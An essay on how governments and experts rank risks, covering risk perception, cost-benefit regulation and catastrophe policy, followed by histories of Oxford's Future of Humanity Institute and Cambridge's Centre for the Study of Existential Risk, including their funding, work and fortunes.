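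The advisers sorted risks to nature and human welfare into three groups. They put climate change, ozone depletion, habitat destruction and the loss of species in the highest, and oil spills and polluted groundwater in the lowest. The four high risks covered huge areas, and the damage would take a very long time to repair, if anyone could repair it at all. The advisers compared early action on such risks to an insurance premium, which is worth paying even when the evidence is incomplete. Edward Teller, by contrast, had treated doubts about nuclear winter as a reason not to act on it.

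The same advisers wrote that subjective values "always will — and should — influence" such rankings. They told the EPA to listen to the public, whose fears partly reflect ideas of justice and fairness. But they also wanted resources to go to the greatest risks, and did not explain what an agency should do when the two aims conflict. *Aiming Before We Shoot* (Reilly 1990), the speech that launched the report, called for a national debate on the question. A note by LSU Law describes the 1987 ranking as a later "cudgel" for people who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test.

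### What people mean by a risk

Since the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic had been studying why lay people and experts disagree about risk. He and his colleagues asked people to rate a long list of activities and technologies for how risky they were and for other characteristics, such as whether people face the danger by choice. They found two main groups of characteristics that tended to go together, which Slovic described in *Perception of risk* (1987).

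He called the first group dread. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel unable to control it or do not choose to face it, if it could kill many at once or threatens future generations, or if some people bear the danger while others benefit. The second group concerns how unfamiliar the hazard is. A hazard scores high here if it is new or invisible, if its effects are delayed, or if scientists do not yet understand it. Nuclear power scores high on both. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the most dangerous, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings mostly followed the number of deaths each hazard causes a year.

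People also misjudge how many deaths different risks cause. In one of Slovic's studies, participants learned that about 50,000 Americans died each year in motor accidents, and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and murder and underestimated deaths from diabetes, stroke and asthma. Psychologists attribute many of these errors to the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, adds that people on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood.

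Slovic thought the mistakes mattered less than the richer idea of risk behind lay people's answers, which he called a "rival rationality". He wrote in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". One of his examples is American coal mining, which between 1950 and 1970 became much safer measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per miner. Both figures are correct, and further measurement won't settle which one to use, because a mine owner might reasonably care more about deaths per ton and a miner about deaths per miner.

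Values of this kind can change a ranking, but only up to a point. Suppose waste sites kill 10 people a year and indoor air pollution kills 1,000, and the public thinks a death from an imposed risk is five times as bad as one from a risk that people could have avoided. The waste sites then count as 50 deaths, and indoor air pollution still comes first. The order would change only if an imposed death counted more than 100 times as much. Few people would defend so large a factor, so a government that still put waste sites first would probably be acting on a mistake about the numbers.

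### The case for insulated experts

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm, hasty laws and uncertain science reinforced one another, so that the government spent fortunes on tiny risks and neglected larger ones. He proposed a small corps of career officials with scientific and administrative experience, authority over several agencies and protection from political pressure.

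This plan is attractive because nobody else has the job of comparing hazards across agencies. An official who regulates waste sites has no reason to give up money so that another department can deal with indoor air. Thomas told EPA Journal that the last 5% of pollution is usually the most difficult and expensive to remove. A corps like Breyer's could notice when the same money would save more lives elsewhere. If its decisions worked, the public might also come to trust it.

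At Breyer's confirmation hearing, Senator Joseph Biden called this kind of thinking "incredibly presumptuous and elitist". He said that Americans already knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors, but feared reactors more. He thought they were entitled to spend their money accordingly, even if people died as a result.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein at first had some sympathy with Biden's side. Sunstein (1997) argued in *Experts, Economists, Democrats* that experts who rank risks ignore features of ordinary people's judgements that are "far from irrational". He also rejected the economists' method of ranking risks by how much people would pay to avoid them, because he thought people's spending as consumers was a poor guide to what society should protect. He called instead for a democratic alternative, though he offered general directions for reform and warned that the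 word "democratic" was no panacea.

By 2001 he had moved much closer to Breyer. He still accepted that people's values should count, but now thought most disagreements about risk came from errors of fact and that sensible laws would be based on statistics. One reason was the availability cascade, which he had described in 1999 with the economist Timur Kuran. When a few people talk about a vivid danger, others call it to mind more easily and talk about it too. Newspapers report their concern, and the danger seems more likely each time somebody mentions it.

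The process keeps going because people treat their neighbours' fears as evidence, and because those who have doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Suppose that everyone in a town has some private evidence about a waste site, which is right 70% of the time. The first two people to speak both think that the site is dangerous. The third person's evidence suggests that it is safe, but two opinions outweigh one, so she agrees with them. Everyone after her does the same, whatever their own evidence suggests. If the site is safe, there is a 9% chance that the first two people will both be wrong and the rest of the town will follow them. A politician who hears from a thousand worried residents therefore has no more evidence than the first two provided.

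Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around an old chemical dump. Sunstein later wrote that "it remains unproven" that the contamination ever seriously endangered anyone. But proof is very hard to get in so small a place. If 1 person in 10,000 develops a particular cancer each year, a neighbourhood of 2,000 people would average two cases in a decade. If pollution doubled the rate, it would average four. Without any pollution, four or more cases would still occur by chance about one time in seven, so a real doubling could easily go unnoticed.

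Sunstein proposed to counter cascades by making agencies compare the costs and benefits of every important rule. Economists usually do this by putting a price on small changes in risk. If workers want an extra $70 a year to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed, then 100,000 of them would together receive $7 million for one expected death. The US government used roughly that value per life for health rules, according to Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*. A rule that costs $70 million and prevents 20 deaths passes easily, at $3.5 million per life. One that costs $700 million and prevents five deaths fails by a wide margin, and the money could almost certainly save more people elsewhere.

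This makes officials consider costs they might otherwise overlook when the public is upset about one hazard. It can also protect people who are getting no attention. Sunstein argued in 2005 that governments should respond to people's values but not to their blunders.

### Facts, values and culture

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, reviewing an earlier book by Sunstein for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, supported cost-benefit analysis but said it was not enough. She pointed out that experts without records to rely on make the same kinds of error as lay people, and that risk models are often wrong by a factor of at least 10,000. She also thought Sunstein left consent out of his comparisons. People may choose to skip exercise, she argued, but a factory has no similar right to poison their water, even if the poison kills fewer of them than skipping exercise does.

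Her point about consent is a good reason to give imposed risks extra weight. Her point about error applies to the public as well as to experts, since distrusting an uncertain estimate doesn't give the public a better one. But it does support publishing the range of estimates, because an agency that publishes only its best guess hides how easily the ranking could change.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) made a deeper objection in *Fear of Democracy*, arguing that people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit their idea of a good society. People who admire business and dislike state control tend to think industry is safe, while those who distrust wealth and hierarchy tend to think it is dangerous. This explains why beliefs about quite different risks go together. For example, Americans who doubt that people are warming the climate are also more likely to think nuclear power is safe,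 though the two questions have little science in common.

If Kahan and his colleagues are right, an expert who dismisses a person's fear as a mistake may also be dismissing one of that person's values. They concluded that cost-benefit analysis separates the law from people's views of an ideal society. But they acknowledged that this separation might be the best argument for cost-benefit analysis, because it keeps regulation from becoming a contest over whose way of life the state endorses.

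Kahan tested part of the theory in an experiment published in 2017. Participants had to interpret a small table of results. Fewer than half got it right when the subject was a skin cream, though people who were good with numbers did better. When the same kind of table concerned gun control, those people did much better than the rest only if the correct answer suited their politics. Teaching people statistics may therefore not bring them closer to the experts on a question that already divides them.

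The facts about a risk, such as whether a dump raises the local cancer rate, still do not depend on people's culture or politics. Many risks also do not divide people politically. People who know more science are more likely to agree with the experts about artificial sweeteners and radiation from mobile phones, as Sunstein's account would predict. Even global warming did not divide Americans much in the early 1990s. An assessment probably has its best chance of persuading people before opinions about the risk come to signal political loyalty.

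### Why politicians want responsive regulators

The economist Roger Noll doubted that elected politicians would accept a body like Breyer's for long. In *Reforming Risk Regulation*, Noll (1996) points out that politicians know no more about most hazards than their voters do, so they have to delegate decisions to specialists whose work they can't judge. If they regulate too early, they may waste a great deal of money, and if they wait, people may die.

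Their solution, in Noll's account, is to design agencies that do little until somebody complains loudly. One way is to choose who bears the burden of proof. American law requires a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe, but the law on toxic substances made the EPA prove that a new chemical was harmful. Another way is to choose who may take part. In the early years of nuclear power, environmentalists had no right to a hearing when a company applied for a licence, and the regulator never seriously delayed a plant. After Congress gave them that right, licensing became slower and safety rules stricter, until new plants no longer made commercial sense.

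On this view, the inconsistency Breyer wanted to cure arises because politicians give voters what they ask for. Noll considered a powerful central regulator, a specialised court and a yearly limit on the total cost of new rules, and thought all three had the same weakness. Each would sometimes block protection that frightened citizens had demanded. Politicians who allowed this would look heartless, so the arrangement would probably not last.

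Politicians do sometimes give up control of unpopular decisions, as many have by handing interest rates to independent central banks. But a rise in interest rates seldom has one identifiable victim, whereas a refusal to clean up a dump may lead to television news reports about a sick child. Noll's prediction has held up so far, in that Congress has never created Breyer's corps. A White House office does review the costs and benefits of major regulations, but it answers to the president.

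Noll wanted the government to spend more on finding hazards early and to publicise what it learned, whether alarming or reassuring. He argued that the press and public would always focus on one danger or another, so officials should try to influence which one. His approach would leave elected politicians in charge, but it depends on people believing what the government tells them.

### Fearing small risks and neglecting large ones

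Breyer and Sunstein complained mainly that the public fears small risks too much. Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe* (2004), complained that rare disasters get too little political attention. He meant only the very largest disasters, and excluded even the influenza of 1918 because it never threatened humanity's survival. He concentrated on asteroids, abrupt climate change, collider accidents and attacks with engineered germs.

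*Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005), a review of the book, gives several of Posner's reasons for the neglect. Most people find the science baffling, and they stop listening after enough false alarms, such as Carl Sagan's forecast about the Kuwaiti oil fires. Decision-makers may do little even when they have a usable estimate of the risk. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) notes that army engineers had put the chance of the New Orleans flood of 2005 at 0.33% a year, or almost 10% over 30 years.

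Posner used cost-benefit analysis to argue for more protection. He valued each life at only $50,000, to show that his case did not depend on a high figure. Counting the 6 billion people then alive and another 6 billion in the future, he put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. Removing a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of extinction would therefore be worth up to $60 million a year, or $8.4 billion a year at the government's figure of $7 million per life.

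That gap comes from the value of a life alone, and the probabilities are usually even less certain. Posner gave no figure for the losses from abrupt climate change because he could not assign it a probability. Wiener adds that the smaller the probabilities a government is willing to consider, the more imaginable disasters it has to consider, and it can't prepare for all of them. Cost-benefit analysis therefore works best for common hazards with good records. For catastrophes, it can show that a cheap precaution is worth taking, but it is much less useful for choosing between expensive ones.

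The two complaints may both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Wiener notes that Posner's claim is complicated by the work of Slovic and others, who found that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded dangers. But people have to think of a danger before they can dread it. Nuclear accidents come to mind easily because most people have seen pictures of one. Nobody alive remembers a giant asteroid strike, so the same mental shortcut that makes people overestimate tornadoes can make them ignore asteroids. The polls in the EPA's 1987 comparison seem to show both errors, with waste sites at the top of the public's list and global warming at the bottom.

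A single expert comparison can therefore expose both kinds of mistake, but correcting them takes different powers. To stop a government overspending on a small risk, officials must be able to refuse a popular demand. That power doesn't help with a risk that nobody has asked the government to regulate, because someone has to start a programme and fund it. Posner's science court is limited in a similar way, since it might suit a dispute over a planned collider, where there is a laboratory to challenge, but not the risk of an asteroid impact, where no one is responsible for the hazard.

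The early research and publicity that Noll proposed suit neglected risks better, but they could also set off a cascade, and people would soon stop listening to a government that publicised every conceivable disaster. Noll also proposed publishing reassuring findings as readily as alarming ones, which would help with both problems.

The public's values are also less of an obstacle with global catastrophes than with waste sites. A global catastrophe could kill enormous numbers of people who never chose the risk, and could harm later generations. Slovic found that lay people care about these features, which simple death counts leave out. If officials gave them more weight, they would rank catastrophes higher, so experts who want more protection have less reason to shield their work from public opinion and mainly need people to notice the danger.

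How much officials can do without much public support depends on the cost. A programme to search for asteroids needs a modest budget maintained from one election to the next, and few voters would object to it. Cutting carbon emissions changes what people pay for fuel, food and heating, and officials could not impose that for long on voters who thought the danger was small.

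## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small, multidisciplinary research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. Its main job was to identify global catastrophic risks, and its founder tried to shield it from the ordinary pressures of academic life. FHI came up with many of the ideas that people now use to discuss human extinction, but it never produced a regular assessment of the risks. Oxford closed it after 19 years.

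### A paper and a benefactor

Nick Bostrom was a young philosopher at Oxford when he published his 2002 paper on existential risks. Others had already thought about human extinction, but Bostrom grouped very different dangers, including nuclear war and machines cleverer than people, under one heading so that researchers could compare them. The paper also introduced differential technological development, the idea that societies should try to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) traces the systematic study of existential risk to Bostrom's early papers. Anders Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

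The institute's money came from James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and written about the future. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it was enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, who did not have to teach and faced less and less pressure to publish in academic journals. In return, they accepted temporary contracts and an ugly office.

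At first this protection was limited. FHI's early work was mostly about the ethics of improving human abilities with drugs and other technology, partly because the European Union would fund it. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and new researchers had to produce work that other academics could recognise. In its first 20 months FHI produced 40 journal papers and five books, though Sandberg admits that some of this work served only to meet grant requirements.

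In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and FHI held a conference of the same name. At a workshop there, participants filled in a survey with their risk estimates. The book and conference brought together specialists who had been studying separate dangers and gave them something like a common field.

### The chapter that took over

Bostrom began a book on existential risks in 2009, but the chapter on artificial intelligence grew until it replaced the rest. The book was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a bestseller. It warned that people might be unable to control machines much more intelligent than themselves. FHI hired its first two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012 and wound down most of its work on human enhancement.

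FHI's choice to work on AI was unfashionable, because few mainstream researchers then thought that AI was advancing quickly, but it has turned out to be a good one. An academy committee could hardly have made it, because committees answer questions that their sponsors have already thought of. FHI could switch subjects whenever Bostrom and his colleagues thought another mattered more.

FHI's researchers also meant to hand subjects on to others. Sandberg describes the usual pattern as finding a neglected topic, showing that researchers could make progress on it, attracting good people to it and then moving on. The clearest example is the governance of AI, meaning the rules and institutions that might keep it safe. Allan Dafoe started a programme on this at FHI in 2017, which became the institute's largest team. The team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the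 independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had earlier helped to set up a similar centre at Cambridge.

### Who paid, and for whom

| Years | Source | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School, Oxford | £1.3 million | Starting and running the institute |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School, Oxford | £1.2 million | Long-range effects of technology |
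| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurer | £0.9 million | Errors in models of catastrophe |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million | General support |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | Research on AI |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | AI, biological risks, long-term strategy |

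These figures come from Sandberg and cover the main grants. Amlin's money paid for work that Sandberg thought useful but not a natural fit. Insurers rely on the same few models of hurricanes and other disasters, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could endanger the whole industry. If each model has a 10% chance of badly underestimating a risk, ten insurers using ten unrelated models have a 1 in 10 billion chance (0.1^10) of all making this mistake. If they all use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10. The same problem can affect a panel of experts who all learned from the same textbooks.

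The 2018 award was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors combined had given in the institute's first decade. Sandberg says it was the largest the faculty had received. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that shared many of FHI's aims, left the institute largely free to choose its own research. The money also supported training, including scholarships for up to eight graduate students, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*.

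But FHI needed the faculty's help to hire researchers with the grant. Open Philanthropy had made part of the award conditional on successful hiring. The faculty had few administrators to handle appointments and later stopped appointments altogether, so a large part of the grant remained unspent.

FHI grew from three researchers and a director to about 40 staff just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Most staff started on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that Oxford finds it almost impossible to dismiss anybody, so short contracts let FHI hire unusual candidates and part with those who did not suit it. FHI offered extensions to perhaps 30% of the staff on these contracts. The short contracts probably helped FHI find original thinkers, but they would have made it hard to keep a team together to update the same assessment every few years.

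### Ideas, limits and advice

Much of FHI's work was developing tools for thinking about risk. One is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described in 2016. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. Publication would do more harm than good, and each laboratory independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Well-meaning scientists should therefore hesitate to act alone when others who could have done the same have held back, and an institution that can coordinate them helps.

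FHI produced the paper on flawed safety arguments for particle colliders and much of the research on the bias that arises because only survivors can study the past. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to estimate an upper limit on the chance that a natural event would wipe out humanity.

The rule of thumb for events that have never happened gives a rough upper limit on the risk of extinction. Our species has existed for something like 300,000 years, so the limit is about 3 in 300,000, or 1 in 100,000, a year, which is about 0.1% a century. A careful estimate also has to allow for survivorship bias, for which the FHI researchers drew on the institute's earlier work.

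Sandberg thinks their result makes a strong case that the risks people create are greater than the natural ones. That conclusion also requires an estimate of the human-made risks, because the result only limits the natural ones. On these rough figures, the human-made risks are greater if together they have more than a 0.1% chance of causing extinction this century. That seems likely to many people who study them, but they have to rely on judgement because engineered viruses and advanced AI have no long record from which to estimate the risk.

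FHI never issued a regular report on all the risks, and its researchers never agreed on a joint set of probabilities. Its surveys of AI researchers, which asked when machines might match human abilities and how badly things might then go, came closest to a repeated assessment. Others ran later rounds in 2022 and 2023. Sandberg says the main finding was how little the experts agreed, and he saw good reason to doubt their forecasts.

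These gaps result largely from how FHI was designed. Updating the same estimates every few years is routine work, which FHI preferred to leave to others, and no government had asked it for a report or set it a deadline. It published some of its best-known studies as its own technical reports, without review by a journal's referees. This freedom suits a group looking for new problems, but a government that wants to compare this year's risks with those of five years ago needs a fixed method and somebody to check the results.

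Governments listened to FHI's researchers. The British parliament invited eight of them to speak, and Bostrom briefed a UN committee in 2015 on the dangers of future technology. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. His book *The Precipice* (2020) brought existential risk to a wide audience, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted him in a speech to the UN General Assembly in 2021. FHI also helped write *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and a minister praised the report in a speech.

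The effects of FHI's advice are harder to identify. Ough writes that FHI helped to shape government policies on biological risks, but gives no example. Sandberg lists many reports and meetings without naming a law or a budget that changed because of them.

### Freeze and closure

In 2020, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring staff and raising money. According to Ough, it sometimes allowed exceptions on hiring. FHI also still received some funding, and Open Philanthropy's list of its grants, *Future of Humanity Institute*, includes $3.1 million for research scholars in 2021. But FHI could not replace most of the people who left, and by June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size.

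The clearest known case of FHI's administrative troubles depriving the public of a useful assessment came during the coronavirus pandemic. FHI researchers had set up a forecasting project that advised officials in several countries and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because some of the money would have gone to software engineers outside Oxford, and the project did not expand.

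Senior staff discussed moving FHI to the physics faculty or an Oxford college, leaving the university, or having a chief executive take over management while Bostrom continued to direct the research. None of this happened, and many were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

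### Why did Oxford close it?

Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university made the decision after considering "the best structures for conducting our academic research", which it does regularly. The spokesperson also acknowledged FHI's important contribution and said researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. The faculty's chair declined to comment. The detailed accounts therefore come almost entirely from FHI's side. Ough interviewed several former staff, and his magazine, Asterisk, receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder.

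Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy". His staff joked about a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. The faculty was used to appointing philosophers who might stay for decades, while FHI wanted to hire quickly and from any discipline. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals and FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

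These differences had existed from the start, so FHI's growth probably explains why relations broke down when they did. It became larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes where odd fish can live. In remarks quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, he wrote that FHI "grew too big for its hole". If growth was the cause, the £13.3 million may have hastened FHI's closure by paying for a much larger institute than the faculty wanted to run.

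FHI also neglected its relationship with the university. Sandberg concedes in his final report that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics and made serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some of the quarrels were over trivial matters, such as the monthly charges the faculty once had to pay for a SIM card that FHI had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more independence, which staff say annoyed the university.

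Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. Bostrom had protected both his researchers and himself from administration to leave time for thinking, but the institute needed someone in charge to deal with the faculty.

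A third explanation is reputation. FHI had close links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Ord helped found the movement, and from 2021 FHI shared a building with some of its organisations. In late 2022 the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of the movement's main donors, collapsed in a fraud that embarrassed his allies.

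In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology, which some of his staff thought insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

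Neither scandal can have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. Relations were "already highly dysfunctional", according to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *FHI has shut down yesterday* who took part in a review of FHI's position at Oxford before the email came out. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The scandals may still have mattered, because they gave other parts of Oxford a reason not to rescue an institute that its own faculty no longer wanted.

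The complaints about bureaucracy and about FHI's behaviour are largely opposing accounts of the same dispute. Both fit the timing, and Sandberg, who had reason to blame Oxford, accepts that FHI was partly at fault. The faculty seems to have been unable or unwilling to run an institute of that size, and FHI's leaders seem to have made it easier for the faculty to refuse. Without the university's records, outsiders cannot say how much each contributed.

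### Where the people and the work went

After FHI closed, Bostrom's website listed him as principal researcher at a new body, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Sandberg joined a centre for long-term research at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Stuart Armstrong, one of the first two AI safety researchers, co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Other former staff moved to AI companies, think tanks and governments.

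FHI's work on AI has survived best. By the time FHI closed, the Centre for the Governance of AI was one of the leading organisations in its field and no longer needed Oxford's permission to hire. FHI's more speculative work, on dangers that nobody had yet named, depended heavily on many kinds of people being in the same place with time to talk. At a farewell gathering in a pub, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation, and that this might be all right.

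Oxford's forecast that its other researchers would carry on has come partly true. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, where Ough reports that he works on AI governance. But the university has also lost the Global Priorities Institute, the institute that most resembled FHI. It opened in 2018 and published many papers in conventional philosophy and economics journals, and Hilary Greaves studied the meaning of existential catastrophe there. Ough offered it as proof that a similar group could survive the same faculty. It closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a reason in its public notice.

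## Cambridge and the other centres, 2011 to 2026

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Its founders announced it in 2012, seven years after FHI opened at Oxford, and it has outlasted FHI. For most of its history it relied on temporary grants, as FHI did, but it now also teaches a master's degree. A few smaller centres, most of them American, study these dangers in other ways. Critics inside the field complain that a handful of like-minded donors pay for much of its work.

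### Making the subject respectable

CSER began with a chance meeting between Huw Price, a philosophy professor at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who helped found Skype. Tallinn told him that, when he felt pessimistic, he thought cancer and heart disease were each less likely to kill him than an accident involving AI. Price was impressed that someone from the industry took the danger so seriously. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had written *Our Final Century* (2003), a book on catastrophic risks.

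When the University of Cambridge announced the plan, Price admitted that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction. He thought this made the danger worse, because if researchers avoid a subject for fear of looking foolish, nobody finds out whether the risk is real. The disease specialists who refused to let David Manheim quote them had the same fear. Price hoped that Cambridge's name would make the subject respectable.

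Rees was more concerned about what the public and governments pay attention to. CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), an editorial by Rees, argues that people in rich countries worry too much about air crashes, possible carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, and too little about events that have never happened but could devastate the world if they happened even once. He told the World Economic Forum (2014) that governments and companies were "in denial" about such risks. Posner had made a similar complaint ten years earlier. Rees wanted scientists to work on the problem full-time.

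### Three years without researchers

CSER had little money at first. Tallinn provided the initial funds, and other donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, paid for a year of workshops, lectures and grant applications. The European Research Council rejected CSER's funding proposal, "A New Science of Existential Risk", in the final round. The first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. That may be why a University of Cambridge job advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, says CSER was founded in 2015.

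The next month CSER started a three-year project with a grant from the American-founded Templeton World Charity Foundation, which describes the project in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. Although nobody can learn about extinction by trial and error, the researchers planned to improve their methods that way. They would write a rough model of what studying and managing extreme technological risks requires, try out parts of it, and learn from what failed.

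In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, and thanked nine other funders by name. They said CSER had changed from a start-up into an established centre. Tallinn co-founded one of the ten funders, the Future of Life Institute, and is the main donor to another, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the ten are not all independent of one another. But the list also includes an environmental foundation, an investment firm and the Templeton charity, so CSER drew on a wider range of donors than FHI did in its last years.

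In November 2023 CSER became part of Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with two centres that study AI (CSER, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*, 2023). CSER had launched one of these centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in 2016. The Leverhulme Centre started with £10 million for ten years, which gave it more security than CSER has ever had.

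### How CSER looks for dangers

A horizon scan is an organised search for developments that few people have noticed. Participants each propose some, score the whole list anonymously, meet to discuss it and then score it again. The process resembles the Delphi method but produces a list of topics instead of probabilities. CSER presented the results of its first scan of biological engineering at a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. It held a workshop for a second scan in October 2019 (CSER 2020). The 38 participants chose 20 issues, including the malicious use of chemicals that affect the brain.

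A scan costs little to run and can identify a danger that no sponsor has asked about. But it can only find things that at least one participant has heard of, so its results depend heavily on who takes part. Unlike most other methods in this field, a scan also lets researchers check its results ten years later, by counting how many of its topics became important and how many important developments it missed.

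CSER also built an automated search for research on catastrophic risks. Volunteers read summaries of papers and marked each paper as relevant or not. A program learned from their choices to predict which new papers they would want to see. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 summaries.

Suppose that 10,000 new papers include 200 relevant ones, and that the program picks out 1,000 papers, 180 of them relevant. The researchers then read a tenth as much and miss 20 relevant papers. The program selects papers similar to those that people have already chosen, so it is most likely to miss one that describes a new danger in unfamiliar words. A horizon scan partly makes up for this, because its participants can bring in ideas from outside the existing literature.

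The centre has held more than 30 workshops for researchers, officials and companies. Its staff designed Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which players act as governments and companies developing AI. In late 2019 they spoke at a conference run by the British defence ministry's think tank and met officials from Singapore.

### Did governments listen?

CSER founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of members of both houses of the British Parliament. Such groups have no power over legislation, but they can invite experts and draw attention to a subject. In January 2020 the group helped to organise a private briefing on biological threats, where Catherine Rhodes, then CSER's executive director, spoke. The group also advised on Lord Bird's Future Generations Bill, which campaigners launched the next month but which did not pass Parliament.

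In 2019 CSER published a report with 59 suggestions for how governments could understand catastrophic risks better, such as improving their forecasts and employing more people with scientific training. The university's press release, *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks* (2019), attributes inaction partly to political systems that give officials little reason to think about distant problems. Rhodes said that Britain was already ahead of most countries in assessing national risks. That makes it harder to credit CSER with later improvements there, since the government might have made them anyway.

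Most claims about CSER's effect come from CSER or the university. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits CSER with leading governments to introduce measures against existential risk, but the only British results it names are the parliamentary group and the campaign for the bill. It also claims that CSER changed international norms on publishing AI research, without giving an example. Some figures, such as the 12,202 visitors to CSER's website over two months, measure the size of its audience.

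CSER also says that workshops it helped to organise at the Vatican contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change. The economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's management board, led this work. The encyclical came out in June 2015, three months before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started, so any influence came from the standing of the people around CSER, not its research programme. A centre can be useful in this way, but governments and churches might have listened to Dasgupta and Rees without it.

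There is better evidence that CSER helped to create other institutions and bring researchers together. The Leverhulme centre is the clearest case. CSER researchers also wrote the review by Beard and colleagues of methods for estimating existential risk, and led the *Climate Endgame* paper. Other researchers have debated both. Somebody could test CSER's influence on governments by checking which of the 59 suggestions each government has adopted, and whether its officials had already planned to do so before 2019.

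### A director for five years, then for one

Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University in New York, became CSER's director in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a $1 million grant that let CSER offer the post for five years. Connelly knew how much harm a mistaken warning can do because he had written a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion", whose experts warned of famines while fertility was falling (CSER, 2023).

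He left after about 18 months to lead work on AI at Columbia. CSER then advertised for a director on a one-year contract from January 2025. According to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the year would allow time to make the case for a permanent post, which depended on the success of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience that did not yet have any students.

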